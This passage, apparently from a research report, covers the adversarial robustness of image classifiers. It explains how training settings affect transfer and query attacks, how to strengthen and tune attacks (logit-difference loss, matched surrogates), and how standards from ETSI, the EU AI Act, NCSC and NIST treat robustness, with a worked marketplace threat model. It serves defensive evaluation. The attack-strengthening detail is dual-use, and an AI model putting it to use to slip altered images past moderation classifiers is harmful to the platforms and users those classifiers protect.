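Related studies don't settle the question. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) found that attacks transferred poorly when their surrogates were trained under different conditions from the target. This suggests that the mismatch protects the target, and that an attacker who matched the target's conditions would remove some of that protection. But *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) cites earlier findings that simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates work better. A surrogate that matched the target exactly might then work less well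 than a smoother one, and the published results would already be close to the best an attacker could achieve.

The earlier paper by Andreina and colleagues adds some evidence about mismatched settings inside an ensemble. Each member was trained on its own share of the data, with a learning rate, momentum and weight decay chosen by a separate search. In a statistical analysis of the CIFAR-10 results, separate tuning was associated with about 35 percentage points more robust accuracy against transfer attacks, while varying the architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule made no significant difference. Separate tuning had no significant effect on Fashion-MNIST, but robust accuracy there was already about 94%.

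The 35 points include the effect of splitting the data as well as that of tuning, because members of the comparison ensemble had the full dataset. In Zimmer and Karame's later experiments at default settings, splitting alone added 7 points with three members and 63 with seven. Andreina and colleagues chose an attack based on several surrogates because they consider it the best strategy for an attacker who knows that the members differ. The surrogates' settings matter as well as their number, and an attacker who knows the defender's procedure can split some data and run the same search.

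A proper test would attack the same target with several groups of surrogates:

| Surrogates | Training | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default settings, as in the published test | Knows only the task |
| Matched | The target's architecture and settings, with new random starts | Knows the configuration |
| Mixed | A spread of plausible settings | Can guess the range |
| Selected | Whichever models best fool a practice target that the attacker has trained | Knows the configuration and adapts to it |

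Each group should have ten models, so that group size doesn't affect the comparison, and every group should use the same attack, images and limit. The tester should repeat the comparison with surrogates trained on separate data, to distinguish the effect of knowing the settings from the effect of knowing the data. If the target is an ensemble with split data, the matched surrogates should be ensembles built the same way.

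An evaluation should report the lowest of the four figures. If the model with 48% robust accuracy still had 45% against the worst group, nearly all the gain would be real, whereas a drop to 5% would mean that almost all of it came from the attacker not knowing the settings. For small CIFAR-10 networks, the matched group requires only ten more training runs, compared with the hundred configurations in Zimmer and Karame's search.

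Not knowing the settings does make attacks harder in practice. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* describes initial attempts to fool the commercial services of large technology companies, in which even transfer attacks were not simple. A defender can reasonably keep the settings private to slow attackers down. But this protection can disappear without warning if the settings leak, and the defender would have to retrain the model to restore it.

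### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare the search to looking for bugs in software. Badly chosen search settings make the model look more robust than it is.

An attack can take too few steps to reach the limit it is supposed to test. Suppose the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels but takes only ten steps of half a level, starting from the original image. No value can then move more than 5 levels.

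A step size of 16 levels is a poor choice because each value jumps from one end of the permitted range to the other, so the attack skips everything in between.

Many attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which can be a bad choice when the model is very confident. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of the right class is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that class. At $p$ = 0.99 the gradient is −0.01, and at $p$ = 0.999999 it is −0.000001. If the model is confident enough, the computer can round the gradient to zero. Attacks can instead use the logit difference, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. Its gradient with respect to the right class's score is 1 however confident the model is.

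In **gradient masking**, the model's gradients are useless to the attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A defence that rounds every colour value to one of a few levels has this effect, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero. The ZOO attack failed against decision trees for the same reason. According to Mura and colleagues, several published defences only obscured the gradients and did not make the model more robust.

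One sign of gradient masking is a query attack that beats a white-box attack. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so a white-box attack that does worse isn't working properly. Another check is to raise the limit on how much the attack can change each pixel to half of the full brightness range. The attacker can then turn every picture into the same plain grey, and a classifier with ten equally common classes can't be right more than 10% of the time. If accuracy stays well above 10%, the attack isn't working.

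### Tuning the attack

The fast minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model, whereas most attacks test a fixed limit. At each step, it tightens the limit by up to 5% if the altered image fools the model and loosens it by the same percentage if not. It then changes the image along the gradient and brings it back within the new limit. For each image, the attack reports a distance, which is the size of the smallest change it found that fools the model. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every limit. If four images have distances of 3, 5, 9 and 12 levels, robust accuracy is 75% at a limit of 4 levels and 50% at a limit of 8.

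In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), Floris, Mura and colleagues ran the fast minimum-norm attack on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. They tried two losses with various optimisers and step-size schedules, and tuned the remaining settings automatically. They also reported the models' AutoAttack scores for comparison.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, one WideResNet-70-16 | Average of nine models |
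|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 71% | 64% |
| Minimum-norm, logit difference | 76–78% | 64–68% |
| Minimum-norm, cross-entropy | 90–100% | 83–96% |

A tester who made an unlucky choice would have concluded that the WideResNet was perfectly robust, although other attacks fool it on more than a quarter of images. Floris and colleagues tuned on only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two losses is far too large to be due to chance.

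Cross-entropy can be a good choice. When Mura and colleagues changed how the attack turns gradients into steps in the 2024 paper, a configuration with cross-entropy ranked second of 12 on one model. An attack's settings interact, much like a model's, so testing them one at a time can mislead.

For the later paper, Mura and colleagues re-evaluated 12 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Each of the 12 attack configurations combined a loss, an optimiser and a step-size schedule. They ran 32 trials for each configuration, using nearly random settings in the first eight and choosing the settings for the other 24 with a statistical model of the earlier results. They aimed to minimise the median distance, which is the distance at which the attack fools the model on half of the images. They then ran the best configurations on 1,000 new images. The table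 compares them with the untuned attack and with the better of two versions of APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size.

| Model | Untuned minimum-norm | APGD | Best tuned minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 74.4% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-152 (CIFAR-10) | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L (ImageNet) | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% |

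The figures are robust accuracies, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points across the 12 models. The tuned attack also beat APGD on ten of the 12, but by 1.4 points at most. For the CIFAR-10 models, that count uses the best of three tuned configurations. The configuration that ranked first in tuning beat APGD on only four of the nine CIFAR-10 models.

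Label smoothing, one of the training settings researchers compare, improved adversarial training by only 0.5 to 1 point. The best attack settings varied greatly between models, with initial step sizes ranging from about 0.03 to 10. Attack defaults that suit ordinary models could therefore be weak against a model with unusual training settings and make those settings look protective. To avoid this, a tester should tune the attack separately for each model, with the same effort for each.

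Tuning one configuration took Mura and colleagues about 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, compared with about 7.5 seconds for a single attack. Tuning all 12 would take roughly 53 minutes per model, much less time than most adversarial training runs.

### Standard tests and adaptive ones

AutoAttack is the nearest thing to a standard test in this research. It combines two versions of APGD with another gradient-based attack and Square Attack, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. None of the four needs tuning by hand, which removes many of the mistakes described above. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can expose some gradient masking.

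A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so a defence with an unusual component needs an attack designed for it, like those that Tramèr and colleagues used. A model protected only by its training settings is easier to test because it has no extra component for the attacker to get around. AutoAttack can run on it directly, and the main adaptive step is to train surrogates with matching settings.

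### What a robustness claim should report

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. Hyperparameters belong with the algorithm. A claim that a configuration makes a model more robust should include at least the following:

1. Which of the four parts the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows the hyperparameters, and how many queries and how large a change the attacker is allowed.
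2. The model's full training configuration, and the spread of results over several training runs.
3. Clean accuracy, the number of images attacked, and whether an image must be classified correctly to count as robust.
4. For transfer attacks, the number of surrogates and their architectures, data and settings, with results for a group that matches the target.
5. The attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and evidence that more steps or another loss would not lower robust accuracy much further.
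6. A white-box result, even if the expected attacker has no access to the weights, along with the checks for gradient masking.
7. Robust accuracy at several limits, and the same tests on a model with default settings.

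## How do trustworthy-AI principles become design decisions?

To apply a principle such as robustness, engineers have to turn it into a number that a model must reach. Published guidance leaves most of that work to them. The British and American cybersecurity agencies advise developers to choose hyperparameters with their threat model in mind, and a European standard from December 2025 requires developers to reconsider threats whenever a setting changes. Neither the agencies' guidance nor the standard gives a value, a range or a pass mark. Developers have to decide how many successful attacks their system can tolerate, and how many ordinary mistakes they would accept to prevent one successful attack.

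### From "robust" to "hyperparameters"

In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the seven requirements is technical robustness and safety, which includes resilience to attacks such as data poisoning and model leakage. The group's checklist includes whether the developer has assessed which forms of attack the system could be vulnerable to. A developer could honestly tick that item after an hour's discussion or a year of testing. The guidelines cover every kind of AI in every industry, so they could hardly be much more specific.

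*Guidelines for secure AI system development* applies the principle to the training run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. It describes the "choice of model architecture, configuration, training data, training algorithm and hyperparameters" as a balance between requirements. It advises developers to base these decisions on their threat model and reassess them regularly as research advances. It also suggests considering adversarial training and regularisation, a group of techniques that includes weight decay.

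Under the agencies' guidelines, choosing a learning rate is a security decision. This fits the evidence, but the guidelines don't specify whether to raise or lower the rate. No fixed recommendation would have worked, because low learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks and reduced it against query attacks. The agencies could instead have asked engineers to report robust accuracy under named attacks at a stated limit. That test would apply to image classifiers of any design and be specific enough to check.

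Where users can change a setting, the agencies want the default to be "broadly secure against common threats". They mostly mean settings of the finished product, such as how much detail its answers reveal. Secure defaults are harder to choose for training, because of the same conflict between defending against transfer attacks and defending against query attacks.

*Machine learning principles*, from Britain's NCSC, gives more detail, and the agency describes it as an aid to decisions rather than a checklist. Its section on choosing a model includes a few numerical rules of thumb, all about dataset size, such as 1,000 images per class for computer vision. Zimmer and Karame trained on about 4,000 images per class, and their default model still failed against every transfer attack.

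The same section warns that a model with too much capacity for its data may be easier to exploit, partly because it behaves unreliably over more of the possible inputs. It suggests starting with simple models and pruning complex ones. In the adversarial-training experiments, however, wider networks were slightly more robust, and Duesterwald and colleagues attributed some failures to networks that were too small. These findings can both be true, since the warning concerns excess capacity and adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training. Simplifying a model could still make it less robust, so it is worth measuring robustness before and after.

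### What the ETSI standard requires

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets requirements rather than only offering advice. ETSI, a European standards body best known for telecommunications, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. Its national members had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

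The standard has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. Under each principle are numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. These provisions bear most directly on training settings:

| Subject | Provision | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5.1.2-2 | Systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Required |
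| Configuration | 5.1.3-1.1 | Threat modelling "when a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated" | Required |
| Documentation | 5.2.4-1 | "a clear audit trail of their system design" | Required |
| Documentation | 5.2.4-3 | "an audit log of changes to system prompts or other model configuration" | Recommended |
| Testing | 5.2.5-1 | Released models "have been tested as part of a security assessment process" | Required |

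None of the provisions specifies a hyperparameter, a value or a particular test. A literal reading of "withstand" would rule out every image classifier in the adversarial-training experiments, because even the best CIFAR-10 models misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. The word must therefore mean "withstand to some degree", but the standard doesn't set the degree. Elsewhere, ETSI accepts that some risk will remain whatever controls a developer applies.

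The standard requires developers to reconsider threats when a setting changes, but only recommends that they log such changes. Without a log, a developer would struggle to show an auditor that the required threat modelling took place. The standard also doesn't define "configuration". A learning rate affects how a model works, but the provision on logging gives only prompts as an example, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the log needn't cover training settings.

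ETSI puts its implementation examples and guidance on assessing conformance in two companion documents. The most concrete technical measure in the standard itself is a limit on how fast outside customers can query a model, given as an example in provision 5.2.2-2. This would slow a query attack but do little against a transfer attack.

### Article 15 and its missing standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 wording, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Act's definition of validation data mentions hyperparameters, describing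 them as "non-learnable parameters" that the data helps to tune, but the Act sets no limits on them.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make a system more robust.

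The delay is partly because the supporting standards are late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. These standards are therefore supposed to supply the technical detail missing from Article 15. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. ETSI's standard is not a substitute, because only harmonised standards bring the legal presumption.

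The standard that matters most for attacks is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a May 2026 draft written to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its table of contents includes adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and lifecycle events that require new tests. The assumptions about knowledge could matter a great deal, because the gains against transfer attacks may depend on the attacker not knowing the settings.

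The draft defines configuration as the "parameters, system prompts, execution settings, and integration settings that influence model behaviour". As with ETSI's wording, it's unclear whether a learning rate counts, since it shapes the model but is used only during training. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies this in the technical documentation.

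Serbia's standards institute lists its public enquiry on the draft as running from 7 May to 6 July 2026 (ISS, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already decided that AI Act drafts could skip the usual formal vote after a successful enquiry. If a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, so an objection to a weak test might not change the first edition.

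A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. In 2025, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal on quality and standards, listed it among the projects supporting the Act.

### NIST and ISO/IEC guidance

NIST, whose catalogue of attacks supplies much of this field's vocabulary, has two further projects under way. The *Cyber SI Profile* will adapt NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) will select and adjust security controls from NIST's main catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. The overlays are more relevant here because they explicitly cover model weights and configuration settings. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Documents issued before the order keep their old names.

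The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have finished their guidance on security threats to AI systems. According to the abstract quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers how to detect and mitigate threats such as data poisoning and model theft throughout a system's life.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Published in October 2026 |
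| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft of May 2026, after public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Published in October 2026 |
| NIST IR 8596 | Cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025; comments under review |
| NIST control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Concept paper of August 2025; outline of one overlay from January 2026 |

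An engineer who needs a robustness threshold this year will therefore have to set one.

### Architectural risk analysis

One way to begin is with architectural risk analysis, a method from software security. Engineers draw the parts of a system and the flows between them, then work out what could go wrong in each part, ideally before anyone has built it. Gary McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia, applied the method to machine learning in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020). They divided a generic system into nine parts:

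1. raw data in the world
2. the assembly of that data into datasets
3. the datasets
4. the learning algorithm
5. evaluation
6. inputs to the finished model
7. the model
8. the inference algorithm that runs it
9. outputs

McGraw and colleagues' analysis lists 78 risks and covers hyperparameters under the learning algorithm. It warns that an attacker who can change the settings can do serious harm. Settings are riskier when small changes have large effects, according to the analysis, and a change nobody notices would suit an insider. Changing a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes only three extra zeros in a configuration file. Somebody would probably notice the resulting drop in clean accuracy, but a wrong weight decay in adversarial training would be harder to spot because it weakens the model while barely changing clean accuracy.

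The method starts from the parts of the system, so it can find problems that a list of known attacks would miss. But a list of 78 risks doesn't show which ones matter for a particular product or how much protection is enough.

Even after mapping risks to controls, designers have to test whether a control works against a given attack. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* matches design-stage controls to threats from the Berryville analysis and from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. One entry recommends a firewall that scans requests for attack signatures, and lists manipulated inputs among the threats the firewall mitigates. Such a firewall can recognise some malicious requests, but a photograph whose colours have shifted by up to eight levels has no fixed signature to detect.

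### Assets, attackers and a pass mark

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to keep banned goods off its site. The marketplace receives 10,000 pictures a day, and sellers have altered 100 of them to get past the classifier. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that models perform on these pictures as they did on CIFAR-10.

The assets include the training data, the weights and the classifier's ability to recognise banned goods. OWASP's *General controls* also lists hyperparameters as assets. Keeping hyperparameters secret offers weak protection because attacks can recover them, so the marketplace should worry more about unauthorised changes to them.

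The attackers are sellers with ordinary accounts. Some are query attackers, who send many versions of the same picture and watch the scores that come back. Others buy altered pictures from someone who has trained surrogate models. The marketplace assumes that neither group has the model's weights.

Next, the marketplace has to decide what it can tolerate. Its staff can find and remove about 40 banned listings a day by other means, so the classifier must stop at least 60 of the 100 altered pictures. Staff can also handle about 1,500 complaints a day about ordinary pictures in the wrong category, which means clean accuracy of at least 85%. "Withstand adversarial attacks" has now become something a tester can check:

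- Robust accuracy is at least 60% under a query attack with 500 queries per picture, and at least 60% under a transfer attack with ten surrogates, including a group trained with the marketplace's own settings.
- Both tests allow changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value.
- Clean accuracy is at least 85%, and the tester reports it for each class.

The numbers depend on the business, so a hospital or a carmaker would set different ones. Each requirement also needs a suitable measure. Attack time, which Barletta and colleagues used for vehicle detectors, would not show whether the classifier stops altered pictures.

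### Two configurations, two kinds of attacker

The simplest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 models that Zimmer and Karame trained at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Neither comes close to the 60% requirement, but the comparison shows how the choice depends on the attacker. If a fixed share $p$ of attacks are transfer attacks and the rest are query attacks, the expected robust accuracies are

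$$R_{0.1} = 0.26(1-p), \qquad R_{0.0001} = 0.48p + 0.13(1-p)$$

The default and the low learning rate are equally robust when $0.13(1-p) = 0.48p$, where $p$ is the share of attacks that are transfer attacks. This gives $p = 0.13/0.61$, or about 21%. The default is more robust below that share, and the low learning rate is more robust above it. If half of attacks are transfer attacks, the default stops 13% of all attacks and the low learning rate stops 30.5%.

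The break-even point depends on uncertain measurements. Using the default's highest query result, 34%, raises the break-even share of transfer attacks to about 30%. The 48% figure is even less certain. If surrogates with matching settings reduced it to 5%, the low learning rate would be better only when transfer attacks made up more than 72% of all attacks.

The share of transfer attacks is also hard to estimate from logs. A query attack may involve 500 requests, while a transfer attack can be a single request that looks like any other. If the two were equally common, transfer attacks would account for about 0.2% of the attackers' requests. The marketplace would have to count attempts rather than requests, and it would still miss successful transfer attacks that nobody noticed.

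Assuming a fixed mix of attacks is fair only if attackers don't react. Once the marketplace switches to the low learning rate, sellers whose ready-made pictures stop working have a reason to try queries instead. If attackers choose whichever method works better, the models should be compared by their lower figures, 0% and 13%. The low learning rate is better by that measure, although 87% of attacks still succeed.

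The share of pictures that withstand attack may be even lower than 13%. An attacker who can try both methods on the same picture fails only if both methods fail, and the share of pictures where that happens can't be higher than the lower figure. The published results don't include that share, so a tester should measure it directly.

### The 12 points of clean accuracy

Most pictures come from honest sellers, and the low learning rate misclassifies more of them. Let $a$ be the share of pictures that attackers have altered, $C$ the clean accuracy and $R$ the robust accuracy. The share of all pictures that the model gets right is roughly

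$$(1-a)\,C + a\,R$$

This is approximate because Zimmer and Karame's looser definition of robust accuracy flatters the less accurate model.

When attackers use whichever method works better, the low learning rate raises accuracy by 13 points on altered pictures and lowers it by 12 points on ordinary ones. If $a$ is the share of all pictures that attackers have altered, the low rate gets more pictures right overall only when $0.13a > 0.12(1-a)$, which requires $a$ to be above 48%. If every attack were a transfer attack, the gain on altered pictures would be 48 points and the threshold would fall to 20%, but few services face attacks even on that scale.

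Security decisions should weigh mistakes by the harm they do, since a banned weapon on the site is much worse than a lamp in the wrong category. On the marketplace's 9,900 ordinary pictures, the low learning rate makes 1,188 more mistakes a day than the default, but it stops 13 more attacks. It is worth choosing only if a successful attack does more than about 91 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If every attack were a transfer attack, it would stop 48 more than the default, and the threshold would fall to about 25 times.

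A marketplace might decide that missing one weapon is worse than misclassifying 91 lamps. It should also check which ordinary pictures the extra mistakes affect. If the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of goods, the sellers of those goods bear most of the burden of protecting everyone.

### Widening the comparison

Better options exist than either of these two models. The other rows in this table come from the same experiments. In each row, attackers are assumed to use the better of the two methods. The last two columns compare each option with the default.

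| Option | Clean accuracy | Lower robust accuracy | Extra ordinary mistakes a day | Extra attacks stopped a day | Mistakes per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 1,188 | 13 | 91 |
| Tuned single model | 87% | 30% | 792 | 30 | 26 |
| Seven models, a seventh of the data each | 86% | 41% | 891 | 41 | 22 |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 68% | 891 | 68 | 13 |

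The low learning rate is worse than every other option on both clean accuracy and the lower robust accuracy, so it isn't on the Pareto frontier, and no attacker behaviour in this model would justify choosing it. Only adversarial training meets both requirements. It needs extra computation only during training, whereas the group of seven runs seven networks for every picture.

Controls outside the model belong in the comparison too. NCSC suggest hiding detailed scores from users who don't need them, and ETSI give query-rate limits as an example. Either could make the model more robust to query attacks without reducing clean accuracy, though sellers can get around a rate limit by opening several accounts. Combining such controls with a configuration that resists transfer attacks might work better than using either alone, but none of these experiments measured the combination.

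### Testing the choice

A team shouldn't use the scores that led it to choose a configuration as proof that the configuration works. If a search tries 100 configurations and keeps the best, that one's score is probably partly due to luck. The final test therefore needs pictures that weren't used in the search, and preferably a tester who didn't run it. ETSI recommends independent security testers.

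The number of pictures limits how precise the result can be. With $n$ pictures and a robust accuracy of $r$, the standard error is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For 68% on 1,000 pictures, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 65% and 71%. This is enough to show that the model meets a requirement of 60%, but not one of 67%. Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty, so the team should train the chosen configuration several times and test each model.

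The adversarially trained model passes only under the marketplace's threat model. With full access to the weights, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 to 48.5%. If a similar result is likely here, the marketplace has to protect the weights or train a stronger model. It still has to run the transfer test with matching surrogates.

### Recording the decision

A later engineer could not understand the choice from the final values alone, so the marketplace should record the threat model, the requirements and who approved them, the full training configuration, and the options it rejected, with the results for each. It should also record software versions, because a library's defaults can change between versions. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, for model components they share. Including the hash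 of the weights in the record identifies exactly which model was tested.

Some of this will become a legal duty for high-risk systems. The 2024 wording of Annex IV of the AI Act requires technical documentation of the main design choices and the reasons for them, including any trade-offs between the Act's requirements. Giving up nine points of clean accuracy for robustness seems to be such a trade-off.

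Openness can conflict with security. NCSC warns that publishing details of a model's architecture and training data can help attackers, for example by letting them build a surrogate from the same parent model, but ETSI recommends making design documentation available to the organisations that run the system. The marketplace can keep the complete record internally, share what its partners need and publish less. It should still set its requirements as if the settings were public, so that a system that meets them would still do so after a leak.

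### When to look again

NCSC and CISA want developers to reassess these choices regularly, and ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version with new security tests. "Regularly" is easy to postpone, so the marketplace should attach specific conditions to the record:

- **Any retraining.** New data or a new library version can change robustness even if the settings stay the same.
- **A leak of the weights.** The 68% no longer applies, and the white-box result becomes the relevant one.
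- **A stronger attack.** If a newly published attack brings robust accuracy below 60% on the marketplace's own model, the configuration no longer meets the requirement.
- **A change in the number of attacks.** At 200 altered pictures a day instead of 100, a model that stops 68% lets 64 through, more than the 40 that staff can handle. The required robust accuracy rises to 80%.

No configuration in Zimmer and Karame's experiments reaches 80%, and neither does the best CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack. If the number of attacks doubled, the marketplace would have to do more than change training settings, such as hiring more reviewers or checking new sellers before they can post.

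## Has following configuration guidance been shown to reduce risk?

None of the surveys and evaluations below shows that teams who followed guidance on training settings suffered fewer attacks or smaller losses. The best evidence on outcomes comes from ordinary IT. Organisations with a British certificate for basic security make 80% fewer insurance claims than similar policyholders without one, though part of that gap may be due to which organisations choose to get certified.

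### Four claims in one

"Following the guidance reduces risk" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A setting changes a laboratory score | Controlled training runs | Good for some settings, such as weight decay in adversarial training |
| Teams adopt the guidance | Surveys or audits | Surveys, many of them small, that rely on self-reports |
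| Adoption changes their models | The same attacks on models from before and after | None in the studies below |
| Attacks or losses then fall | Incident or insurance records for adopters and others | None below for training settings, some for ordinary IT |

A setting that has a large effect in the laboratory can have very little effect on total losses. Suppose a setting halves the success rate of one kind of attack, and that kind of attack causes a tenth of all losses. If a quarter of teams adopt the guidance and half of those retrain their models, total losses fall by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. A team that retrains its models reduces its own losses by 5%.

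### Who has adopted it?

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021), in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, tried to turn the European expert group's principles into practices a team could follow. They drew on 13 articles to compile 14 practices, such as testing training data for social bias and having outsiders audit the application. Only one practice covered security, from adversarial examples to penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in). In an online survey, teams then rated how far they had adopted each practice on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

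The security practice had the lowest adoption of the 14. Risk assessments and outside audits also had low adoption, while agreed procedures for deciding trade-offs were more widely adopted. Serban and colleagues collected 103 answers in three months and kept 42 after removing people who weren't on a machine-learning team or had skipped too many questions. People who volunteer for a survey on trustworthy machine learning probably care about it more than most, so true adoption may have been even lower. The researchers also asked about the effects of adoption, but the paper reports no results for that question.

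Low adoption of "security" is weak evidence about how teams choose hyperparameters. SE-ML's catalogue entry for this practice, *Assure Application Security*, lists code reviews, security analysis tools, penetration testing and exercises in which staff play the attacker. A team could do all of these without changing hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

Serban and colleagues suspect that teams hold back because the research is hard to apply. They also point out that attackers have breached every defence against adversarial examples. Every defence does fail some of the time, but the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models still withstand about three-quarters of attacks.

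Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has run two larger surveys. For its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers telephoned 10,924 businesses and completed 350 interviews, a response rate of 3%. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses of all kinds between August and December 2025.

| Survey | Businesses asked about AI security | Have practices for it | Do not |
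|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 239 current users of AI | 40% | 47%, with 13% unsure |
| 2026 | The 31% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI | 24% | 38% plan them within a year, 31% have no plans |

The surveys behind the drop from 40% to 24% covered different mixes of firms, so the drop doesn't show that businesses abandoned AI security. The newer survey includes firms that are only considering AI and have little to secure yet. The older one over-represented medium and large firms, and DSIT warns that its results do not represent businesses in general.

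The 2024 survey asked 150 businesses that had AI security practices, or intended to, what those practices were. Of these, 29% didn't know, 27% mentioned firewalls for AI, and 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties. The list of answers includes no training settings.

Most of these businesses couldn't have changed a training setting themselves. Only about 20 of the 94 firms that used machine learning (21%) had developed it in-house. The rest mostly bought a finished product or paid someone else to build one, so guidance on hyperparameters has to reach their suppliers. Customers put little pressure on those suppliers. Of the 350 businesses, 39% expected no particular security features in AI products, and another 33% were unsure.

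### Finding a problem and leaving it

Teams don't always fix the weaknesses they know about. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024), 34 practitioners described how they handle problems with privacy, fairness, transparency and security. Half said they had found such a problem and not fixed it. Twelve had fixed it themselves, and five had left it to a third party.

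Of the twelve people who answered a further question about what had stopped them, seven said the fix would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse, for example by lowering accuracy. Nobody said the team had no idea what to do. Adversarial training has both drawbacks. However, the answers don't separate security problems from the other three kinds, and the researchers used their own contacts to recruit people who already knew something about trustworthy AI. Even in this group, generating adversarial examples was the least used way to look for problems.

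Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found a similar worry about accuracy among 12 professionals. About two-thirds expected security practices to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, whereas a background in machine learning made no significant difference. That would be a problem if it held generally, because machine-learning engineers choose the hyperparameters. But the sample, recruited partly at a conference for women in cybersecurity, is too small and unrepresentative to show whether it does.

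These researchers asked people questions but did not test the teams' models, so nobody knows whether the teams that adopted security practices ended up with more robust ones. It isn't safe to assume that they did, because two teams could follow the guidance and move the same setting in opposite directions.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the guidance to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteer teams, wait for all the teams to retrain their models, and run the same attacks on every team's old and new models.

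### What recorded incidents involve

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes. Their descriptions break down as follows:

| What the practitioner described | Number |
|---|---|
| Altered or manipulated inputs | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
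| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or blank | 9 |

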